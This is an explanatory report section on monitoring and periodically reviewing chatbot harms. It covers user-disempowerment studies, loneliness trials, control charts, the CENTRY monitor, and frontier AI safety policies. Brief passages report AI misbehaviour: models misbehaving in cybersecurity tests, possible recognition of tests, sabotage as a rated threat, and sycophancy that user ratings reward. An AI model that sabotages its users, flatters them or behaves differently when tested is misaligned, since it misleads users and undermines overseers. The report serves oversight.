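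Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so their method would miss the woman with forty chats. Under their definitions, asking whether to send a text is mild at most, and handing over many decisions across different areas of life is severe. She would appear in the data as a series of mild cases. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend that future studies follow people across sessions and interview them.

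The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this test is lenient because it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

#### A rising trend, and better ratings from users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers tracked changes over time using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

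The rise began shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't attribute it to those models, because it continued for several months and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. People were also discussing risky topics more often, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rates went up within those topics too. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models got better, fewer people may have sent a thumbs-down over simple failures, so personal conversations made up more of the rated sample.

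Users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Ratings were also above average where the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, but well below average where the user had acted against their own values, probably because the signs of this often include regret. Ratings are therefore as poor a guide to reality distortion as to sycophancy.

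This doesn't prove that users liked the disempowering parts, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw it into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so training with it would leave the problem about the same, at least on these prompts.

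### What randomised trials have found

Researchers can't tell from either company's logs whether chatbots cause these problems. To find out, they need to decide who uses a chatbot and how, ideally at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day in one of nine randomly assigned ways, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three types of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The researchers measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

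| Comparison | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or expressive voice | Researchers, at random | No significant effect |
| Open-ended, personal or non-personal topics | Researchers, at random | No significant effect |
| More or less time with the chatbot | Participants | Heavier users did worse |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | Participants, before the trial | More dependence and problematic use |
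| Chatbot or no chatbot | Nobody, since everyone had one | Unknown |

The first two rows follow the revised abstract. The March 2025 version reported several effects, including better results for voice than for text on some measures, but these should no longer count as established.

Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so the finding that heavier users did worse is correlational. The finding that people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it is also correlational. Fang and colleagues also point out that without a group that used no chatbot, they can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of, say, the holiday season. Participants were on average less lonely at the end, but this might have happened without the chatbot.

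*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with a companion bot for 21 days with a control group who played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, and it was no more habit-forming than the games. In a follow-up survey, 22% of the chatbot group had kept using it after the trial, while 62% of the control group had kept playing.

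*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how the chatbot behaved, which is closer to what a developer can change. The researchers adjusted a model internally so that it either sought or avoided a relationship with the user. People felt slightly better right after talking to the relationship-seeking version, but the benefit shrank with repeated sessions. After a month, the researchers found no discernible difference in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% range of −0.05 to 0.05) or in social health.

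This is fairly good evidence that a month of such use does little to the average person, but it is much weaker evidence about rare harm. Suppose a chatbot lowers the wellbeing of 0.15% of its users by two standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest. The average would fall by 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for any of these trials to detect. And if 0.15% of people show heightened attachment in a given week, a trial with 981 participants would include one or two of them.

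### Do distressed people simply seek out chatbots?

If lonely people turn to chatbots for company, heavy users will be lonelier than others even when chatbots do no harm. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the rest become heavy users, then 60 of the 140 heavy users, or 43%, are lonely. Only 16% of the other 860 are lonely. An evaluator who saw only these two percentages might conclude that chatbots make people lonely, though in this example they have no effect.

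People in distress seek out chatbots. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), people who had used one during a mental health crisis said they had deliberately chosen it for support. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support, after finding accounts of such use on Reddit. But both studies recruited people who had already turned to AI, so neither can show how much of the link between distress and heavy use comes from people seeking help.

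Measuring loneliness at the start of a study lets researchers compare people who began equally lonely, but it doesn't account for later changes in their lives. If a man's marriage ends in the second week, and he becomes lonelier and talks to the chatbot more, the data will look as if the chatbot made him lonelier.

Two studies that followed people for about a year found some evidence of harm but only partly solved the problem of measuring it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) studied more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.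 Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

The Character.AI study surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 again after an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who were still heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for initial wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found that this link was mainly explained by less in-person contact with other people. The effects were small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense had wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this reduced contact.

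The study measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use, so it can't show whether chatbot use led people to see less of their friends or the reverse. Almost 63% of participants had also dropped out by then, mostly because they had left the platform the researchers recruited from. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intense use than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for known differences like these but say they can't rule out others.

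The objection is therefore right about part of the pattern, and the evidence for additional harm from chatbots is still weak. A survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes also fits this reading. In their model, usage didn't directly predict loneliness, but factors such as neuroticism and the size of a person's social network helped explain it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* warns that loneliness and chatbot use can also reinforce each other, when a lonely person turns to a chatbot for quick relief and ends up more isolated.

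Evaluators can judge a reply without resolving this. Even if a man was lonely before he opened the app, they can check whether the chatbot encourages him to see his brother or tells him that his brother doesn't understand him. But they can't use the number of lonely users to measure the damage.

### Designs that could separate cause from selection

Researchers could pay people who already use companion chatbots heavily to stop for a month, choosing at random who stops now and who stops later. This would test the people most likely to be affected, whereas most participants in a general trial may never become attached. The design also avoids giving anyone a chatbot that might harm them, but some heavy users rely on their chatbot for support, so the researchers would have to offer them another source of support.

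Surveying people several times would help with cases like that of the man whose marriage ended. With monthly answers, researchers can compare each person with their own usual level and check whether a rise in chatbot use comes before or after a rise in loneliness. Two surveys a year apart can't show this order. Even monthly surveys can't fully rule out an outside event that affects both.

Unlike outsiders, developers can release an update to a random half of users first. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of attachment and a developer hopes its new model will reduce this to 0.10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 78,000 users in each group. No academic trial mentioned here comes near that size, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could easily reach it, and could follow both groups for months rather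 than only for the first few days.

Such an experiment would show the effect of changing the model, which is usually the decision a developer faces, but not the effect of having a chatbot at all. It would also need evidence from outside the logs, because if the new model politely deflected declarations of love, people would probably write fewer of them even if they felt just as attached. The developer would have to ask a sample of users in both groups how they were sleeping and how often they had seen their friends.

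## How a review cycle runs

A periodic review is a scheduled reassessment of a system's risks and safeguards that ends in recorded decisions. Reviewers use evaluators' labels, users' complaints and trial results to update the risk register, which lists each known risk with its rating, safeguards, responsible person and next review date.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, following the international standard ISO 31000. Planning includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. The paper leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable, but a review can sensibly follow the same order. Reviewers who see the month's figures before agreeing on a limit may well set it just above those figures.

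### One review from start to finish

Suppose a chatbot developer holds a review every four weeks. As in the invented service, a filter flags 100,000 conversations a week and evaluators read 1,000 of them. They have been confirming about 8 cases of emotional reliance a week. At the last review, the team retrained the model on better replies and predicted in writing that this would halve the number of confirmed cases.

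The reviewers first gather the labels, complaints, incident reports and evaluators' free-text notes from the period between the last meeting and an agreed cut-off date. They also need a list of everything that changed in that period, including the model, the rubric and the filter, because without it they could mistake the effect of a stricter rubric for a decline in the chatbot's performance.

The reviewers then compare predicted harm with observed harm. The team predicted that retraining would halve the confirmed cases in the sample from 8 a week to 4, or 16 over four weeks, but the evaluators confirmed 26. That corresponds to about 650 cases a week among all flagged conversations, with a 95% range of roughly 425 to 950. The range includes the old level of 800 but not the predicted 400, so the retraining probably did less than the team expected and may have done nothing. Without the written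 prediction, the reviewers might have called the fall from 800 to 650 progress.

Next they re-rate each entry and add new ones. The register might look like this afterwards:

| Risk | Cases predicted | Cases confirmed | Rating | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 16 | 26 | Stays high | Patch: correct the training examples and retrain |
| Flattery about users' writing | 40 | 37 | Stays low | Accept until the next review |
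| Reinforced delusions | 4 | 5 | Rises from medium to high | Restrict: stop using memories of earlier chats in flagged conversations |
| Advice to stop taking prescribed medicine | None, new entry | 3 notes from evaluators | Medium, provisional | Write a rubric entry and read more conversations |

The count for delusions hardly changed, but the rating for delusions rises because, in one of the five cases, a relative wrote that the user had gone to hospital. Ranking risks by count alone would put flattery about writing at the top of the register.

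The team can respond to a risk in five main ways:

- Accept it and write down why. Ziosi and colleagues count only measures that make harm less likely or less severe as mitigation, so acceptance is a decision to tolerate the risk and protects nobody.
- Restrict who can use the system, or what they can use it for.
- Patch the system by changing its instructions, filters or training.
- Roll back to the previous version.
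- Withdraw the system.

A rollback is quick, as OpenAI's reversal of its April 2025 update showed, but it helps only if the earlier version didn't have the problem. Here the previous model produced about 8 cases of emotional reliance a week, so going back to it wouldn't help. Retraining may work better but takes longer. If the harm is serious, the team can restrict the system the same day and lift the restriction once a fix has worked.

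Each response needs one named person and a deadline. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system, they found that two people shared the formal duty of oversight and that responsibility could get lost between them.

The team can also use the 26 confirmed conversations to test future versions of the model. It should keep some of them out of the training data, because a model trained on a conversation may handle that one well and still fail on similar ones. Finally, the reviewers write down new predictions and set the next review date, which can be earlier for a high-rated risk than for a low-rated one.

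### The radiology template

The same template gives a fuller example, a review of the hospital's head-scan tool. At weekly or monthly meetings, senior radiologists and safety teams look at how often the tool raises alerts, patterns in its false positives and false negatives, clusters of cases in which radiologists overrode it, incident and near-miss reports, and changes in how long scans take to report. They also look at IT tickets and unusual processing times, because a tool can disrupt a department even when its findings are correct.

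The reviewers rate each problem by its scale, persistence and clinical impact. Suppose the tool has missed small bleeds on scans from one machine for two months. The problem might affect 3% of patients, and a missed bleed could be fatal. A surge of false alerts on a single morning may affect more patients, but it would get a lower rating because it ended by itself and radiologists caught the errors.

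Before they choose a response, the reviewers have to ask what caused the problem. The template lists several possibilities:

- The model's performance has drifted.
- The hospital's scans differ from the data the model was trained on.
- The interface leads people to misuse the tool.
- Staff are overworked or have had too little training.

Retraining the model would do little to fix a confusing screen. A chatbot team similarly has to choose what to change, since a rise in emotional reliance could come from the model's tone, a new memory feature or a marketing campaign that attracted lonely users.

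Authority is also divided. In the paper's example, a clinical safety officer reviews emerging patterns, and a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups. The clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected uses and report the problem to the vendor. The hospital depends on the vendor for some repairs, so restricting or suspending the tool may be all it can do alone. Companies that build products on another developer's chatbot model are in much the same position. The reviewers record their findings, reasons and decisions in audit reports, incident analyses and change records.

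Gaube and colleagues list some ways reviews can go wrong. Averages may hide clinically important errors, logs may be incomplete, and staff may get so used to a fault that they stop treating it as one.

A sudden shift in performance is one of the events that trigger an extra review, but the template doesn't define "sudden", so each hospital has to choose its own threshold.

### Why dates alone are too slow

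A harm that starts at a random moment continues, on average, for half the interval between reviews before anyone discusses it. With reviews every six months, that is 13 weeks. At 1,000 cases a week, the harm would cause about 13,000 cases before the next review, and up to 26,000 if it began just after the last one.

This assumes that reviewers notice the harm at the first review. If they have only a 50% chance of noticing it at each review, the average wait is one and a half intervals, or 39 weeks, and the number of cases rises to 39,000. The team also needs time to carry out its decision, and each week it takes adds another 1,000 cases.

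More frequent reviews shorten the wait, but each added review shortens it by less. The last column below assumes that one such harm starts each year and that the next review always finds it.

| Interval | Reviews a year | Average cases before a review | Cases avoided per added review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 26,000 | – |
| 6 months | 2 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 3 months | 4 | 6,500 | 3,250 |
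| 1 month | 12 | about 2,200 | about 540 |
| 1 week | 52 | 500 | about 42 |

Moving from yearly to six-monthly reviews adds one meeting a year and avoids 13,000 cases, while moving from monthly to weekly reviews adds 40 meetings and avoids about 1,700. Weekly reviews may still be worthwhile for a serious harm, but the same staff would probably prevent more harm by reading conversations and following up on a trigger.

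Practitioners haven't agreed on an interval. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, along with whether time, events or both should determine the schedule. One person at the NIST workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The literature Rao and colleagues reviewed also included the question of when a developer may stop re-evaluating a model, for example after a more powerful one replaces it. Intervals differ even within the framework by Gaube and colleagues, in which the hospital reviews its scan-reading tool weekly or monthly and clinicians review automated insulin pumps every quarter.

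### Setting a trigger

Workshop participants also told Rao and colleagues that monitoring needs performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that start a review or a correction. The simplest threshold is a control limit. The team works out how much a count normally varies, sets the limit from that, and holds a triggered review when the count goes above it.

Take the baseline of 8 confirmed cases a week. If the cases are independent of each other, the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 2.8. A common choice is to set the limit three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the mean:

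8 + 3 × 2.83 = 16.5

The first whole number above this is 17. At the baseline rate, a count of 17 or more occurs by chance in about 0.4% of weeks, so the team would get roughly one false alarm every five years.

The limit is also slow to detect moderate increases. If the true rate rises by half, to 12 a week, the chance of seeing 17 or more cases is only about 10% each week. The team would wait an average of ten weeks for an alarm, with about a one in three chance of waiting longer. Each confirmed case represents 100 among the flagged conversations, so the increase means 400 extra cases a week, or about 4,000 over the average wait. If the rate doubled to 16, the alarm would come after a little over two weeks on average.

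The team could lower the limit to 15 cases. The average wait for an alarm would then fall from ten weeks to just over four, but false alarms would rise to about one every 58 weeks.

### Adding up small excesses

A control limit treats each week separately, so a team that sees 13, 12 and then 14 cases gets no alarm even though three such weeks in a row are unlikely at a baseline of 8. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

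new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's count − 10)

The reference value of 10 is halfway between the baseline of 8 and the rate of 12 that the team wants to detect. At the baseline, the weekly count averages 2 below the reference value, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 12 a week, the total rises by 2 a week on average. The team gets an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, say 10.

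Suppose the next six weekly counts are 11, 13, 12, 9, 14 and 13. The running total is then 1, 4, 6, 5, 9 and 12, and the alarm comes in the sixth week, even though every count is well below 17.

The next table compares the two methods. The waits for the cumulative sum assume that the total starts at zero.

| Rule | False alarms at 8 cases a week | Average wait if the rate rises to 12 |
|---|---|---|
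| 17 or more cases in one week | one in about 270 weeks | about 10 weeks |
| Cumulative sum reaches 10 | one in about 330 weeks | about 5.5 weeks |
| 15 or more cases in one week | one in about 58 weeks | about 4.4 weeks |
| Cumulative sum reaches 6 | one in about 55 weeks | about 3.5 weeks |

With a threshold of 10, the cumulative sum takes a little over half as long as the three-sigma limit to detect the increase, and it gives slightly fewer false alarms. On average, about 2,200 extra cases occur before the alarm, down from about 4,000. Lowering the threshold to 6 detects the increase another two weeks sooner, but the team gets a false alarm about once a year instead of once every six years. For a sudden doubling of the rate, the cumulative sum has almost no advantage over the three-sigma limit.

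Even one false alarm a year per chart adds up when a register has many entries. If a team keeps a separate chart for each of 50 risks, all with this baseline, a threshold of 6 gives nearly one false alarm a week, and a threshold of 10 gives one about every seven weeks. The team could reasonably use the lower threshold only for the most serious risks, and begin each triggered review with an hour of reading instead of a full meeting.

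In that first hour, the team should also check how the evidence was collected. If the evaluators read 1,500 conversations a week instead of 1,000, the expected count goes from 8 to 12 with no change in the chatbot. A looser filter or a new rubric can also shift the count. A worsening filter can hide a real increase, so the team still needs its random sample of unflagged conversations.

The baseline can also hide a slow deterioration. If the harm rate rises by 5% a month and the team resets the baseline to the latest average at every review, each month looks nearly normal, but after a year the rate has gone from 8 to more than 14. Reviewers should therefore keep the baseline fixed until they decide to change it, and record the reason for any change in the register.

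### CENTRY's running estimate of risk

The team can't tell from a rising count where the problem comes from. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes software that would continuously estimate the source and adjust the system automatically. The software attributes risk to the datasets a system uses, the hardware available to it, and the model.

CENTRY treats the monitored system as a black box. It uses records of what the system was observed to receive and do, a record of CENTRY's own past interventions, and a starting estimate of the risk from each source. Banerjee and Raju compare this estimate to a film rating, which a board gives before anyone knows how a particular audience will react. A dataset's starting estimate might depend on where the data came from and how easily someone could have tampered with it. Developers would train CENTRY on a database of past behaviour paired with its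 likely causes, with each pairing supported by evidence such as a controlled experiment or an incident investigation.

The software then repeats a cycle:

1. Predict the next interaction.
2. Measure the surprise, which is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability CENTRY had given to what actually happened.
3. Explain the behaviour by updating the estimated risk from each source, and intervene if a rating exceeds its limit.
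4. Learn from the result by updating both the predictions and the rules for intervening.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. CENTRY had assigned such confident, unsourced replies a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −log(0.04), or about 3.2. This is above the example's threshold for extra investigation, which is 2.5, or a probability of about 8%.

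CENTRY then puts the probability of elevated risk at 0.977 for the dataset, 0.011 for the hardware and 0.036 for the model. The dataset exceeds its limit of 0.3, so CENTRY disables an unreliable source of documents and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that these changes will lower the dataset's probability to about 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers for illustration. They haven't tested CENTRY on a real system, though they propose four kinds of tests:

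- Check its predictions on interactions it hasn't seen.
- Damage one component on purpose, for instance by degrading the data, and see whether the right rating rises while the others stay stable.
- Measure detection delays, false alarms and recovery after a temporary fault.
- Compare its interventions with other policies and with no intervention.

The second test is the most informative, because reviewers could act on CENTRY's diagnosis only if it usually named the right component.

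The paper offers mathematical guarantees instead of experiments, and these guarantees depend on strong assumptions. One guarantee limits the average time CENTRY takes to detect a lasting rise in risk. But the proof assumes that CENTRY is given the size of the change and correctly accounts for it from the moment it happens, whereas a real monitor would have to discover the change first.

Another guarantee limits false alarms. If the threshold is *d* standard deviations above the normal level, false alarms occur in at most ½ × exp(−*d*²/2) of time steps, provided that CENTRY's estimate has settled and follows a bell curve. For *d* = 3, the limit is about 0.56%, or about 5,600 false alarms per million interactions if each interaction is one step.

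CENTRY is also a poor fit for harms between a person and a chatbot. Its three sources don't include the user's state of mind or the relationship that develops over many conversations, although Banerjee and Raju say developers could add more sources. They also point out that a harmful interaction may be statistically unsurprising. If a chatbot flatters everyone, CENTRY will learn to predict flattery, so another flattering reply will produce little surprise. The risk ratings could still rise, but only if the training records already linked flattery to a cause.

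Two of the proposal's rules are also good advice for human reviewers, who could adopt them without the software. CENTRY keeps new explanations provisional until later evidence supports them, so that it doesn't treat its own guesses as facts. When the cause is unclear, it can choose a low-effort, reversible step, such as recording more data about the most suspicious component.

### Should reviews become less frequent?

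Drug regulators solved part of the timing problem with a schedule that changes as experience accumulates. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, a company must send regulators periodic safety update reports. These reassess the balance of a drug's benefits and risks and estimate how many people have taken it. The default schedule is:

- every six months from authorisation until the drug goes on sale
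- every six months for the first two years on the market
- once a year for the next two years
- every three years after that.

Regulators can set a different schedule for a particular substance or demand a report at any time. After assessing a report, they can leave the drug's authorisation unchanged, change its terms, suspend it or revoke it. Companies must also report serious suspected side effects individually within 15 days, rather than waiting for the next periodic report.

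The lengthening intervals make sense for a drug because the substance stays the same. If millions of people have taken a tablet over four years, a fifth year of use will usually reveal less than the first. New risks can still appear, for example when doctors prescribe the drug to different patients, but the old evidence remains relevant.

Evidence about a chatbot goes out of date when the developer changes the model. If a developer updates its chatbot every four months, one three-year interval would cover nine versions. Even six months can be too long. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 replaced a version from August 15 that year, so a six-monthly schedule could have skipped the August version. Restarting the drug schedule with every update wouldn't help with a chatbot updated every four months, because the next version would arrive before the first six-monthly report was due.

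A popular chatbot can also reach far more than a million people on the day of an update, whereas a new drug may take years to reach a million patients. Harms that develop quickly will therefore show up within days, but harms that take months of use to develop will not, however many people use the chatbot.

Reviewing most often when least is known could still work if the schedule followed versions instead of years. Suppose a developer updates its model every 16 weeks and has capacity for four reviews per version. It could hold them 1, 3, 7 and 15 weeks after each update instead of every four weeks. A harm that arrives with the update would then wait one week for a review instead of four. But the later intervals are longer, so a harm that starts at a random time would wait 2.75 weeks on average instead of 2, and triggers matter most during those intervals.

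The schedule can differ between entries in the register. An update that changes only how a chatbot writes code gives the team little reason to restart the reviews of emotional reliance, if a quick test confirms that the chatbot's replies to lonely users haven't changed. The team should restart them after an update to the chatbot's personality or memory. For harms that develop slowly, the team also needs a longer review, perhaps once a year, that follows the same users across several versions. A team that reviews only the latest version would start over every 16 weeks and could miss a dependence that took six months to develop.

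## Review schedules set by laws, standards and company policies

The review dates discussed so far are set by the team itself. Some laws also set deadlines, and several large AI developers have published policies on when they will reassess their models. Anthropic's timetable is among the most detailed, but it covers only catastrophic risks.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the breakdown of global systems. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It describes the situation as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

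For each threat, the report has to present evidence about what the models can do, describe the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. Anthropic also has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report then reviews safeguards that have changed and decisions to use new models internally since the last report, and has to discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable.

Two events require an extra analysis between reports:

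- Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, either from automated research or from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend). The analysis is due within 30 days.

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, only after approving it. Both bodies must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that it adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' models.

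Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company once finished a round three days late. Anthropic (2026) lists this among its past failures to follow the policy to the letter, and explains that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension seems reasonable even though it followed a missed deadline, because the delay did little harm and a team that is always running the next round of tests has no time to improve them.

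Anthropic's policy sets no penalty for a missed report. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the company has to investigate them and correct any it confirms. About once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

### What the 2026 reports contained

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, appeared in February and rated four threats:

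| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups use AI to get chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use AI to create new weapons of this kind | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

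The non-profit METR, which had access to some unpublished material, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

Anthropic published the next report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. It described a gap that the February report had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without screening that could have stopped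 even a low-skilled attacker.

A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no count could rise and set off an alarm. More frequent reviews would not have helped either, because the February report, as Anthropic now admits, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The gap was in the company's arrangements for human evaluation, which reviewers may easily think of as a safeguard and forget to list as a risk.

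To check whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

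This is reasonably reassuring, but staff read only transcripts the model had flagged, so they couldn't tell how much it had missed. Anthropic itself concluded that similar problems were now more likely to exist.

Anthropic then revised its February assessment from "very low" to "low". Few safety reports correct the previous one, and this correction was partly due to the policy's requirement to look back.

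Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also shows how much a rating depends on judgement. The company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff had argued on both sides. The report's discussion of misalignment runs to more than 60 pages and includes a list of limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

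Anthropic also asked its Mythos 5 model to check the draft against internal documents and messages. The model took 24 minutes to write a review that described the draft as largely faithful but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published the report without addressing it in more detail. Such a review is quick and can search records that are closed to outsiders, but a Claude model was assessing the safety of Claude models, a conflict of interest which the model disclosed at the start of its review.

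The two reports are also harder to compare because Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons between them. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers. Since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording matches the danger better, which may be true. But readers still can't easily tell whether the danger grew between February and August, just as reviewers can't easily compare a month's scores if evaluators changed rubrics halfway through.

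### When Anthropic must ask outsiders

Version 3.4 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The public version must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that it leaves out too much for a reader to meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

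Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review at any time. It had not used this power by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

When a review is compulsory, the trust approves the reviewers, who may not have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of when the board and the trust receive theirs, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

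The threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. "Double" means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. If computing power and better algorithms together had made training 9 times as effective each year, the doubled rate would be about 81 times a year (9 × 9). The July version also made clear that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have slowed without AI's help.

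Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told US securities regulators it had based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the announcement, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold.

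Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, but together they leave it unclear whether the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, needs an outside review. The rule on compulsory review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, so it might not apply to a report that covers only models like Mythos 5.2. Elsewhere, the policy lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for when the threshold is met, without mentioning redactions, but a footnote describes that list as a summary that adds no separate commitments. The trust could remove the doubt by requesting a review.

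Outsiders may also notice a crossed threshold earlier. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 12 weeks after the report it examined. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. He promised a further report on where the company stands against its policy.

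The policy may change again before February. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. The company has also admitted that it did not always notice promptly when its development was accelerating. A trigger that depends on the company noticing the acceleration can therefore activate late, even if everyone acts in good faith.

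### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a comparison of twelve frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework ties reviews to new models and major changes rather than to set dates. Before OpenAI releases a new frontier model, staff report on its capabilities and safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders. A large jump in capability or a significant change in how people can use a model can also prompt a new assessment. The framework tracks risks of "severe harm", such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

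The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework also included persuasion as a tracked category. OpenAI removed it in 2025 and now handles it through its Model Spec and its rules for users, so the framework's reviews no longer cover the category closest to a chatbot's influence on its users.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This is closer to the harms that chatbot evaluators look for, but it requires severe, large-scale harm and a person who misuses the model. It therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters users because its training rewarded flattery.

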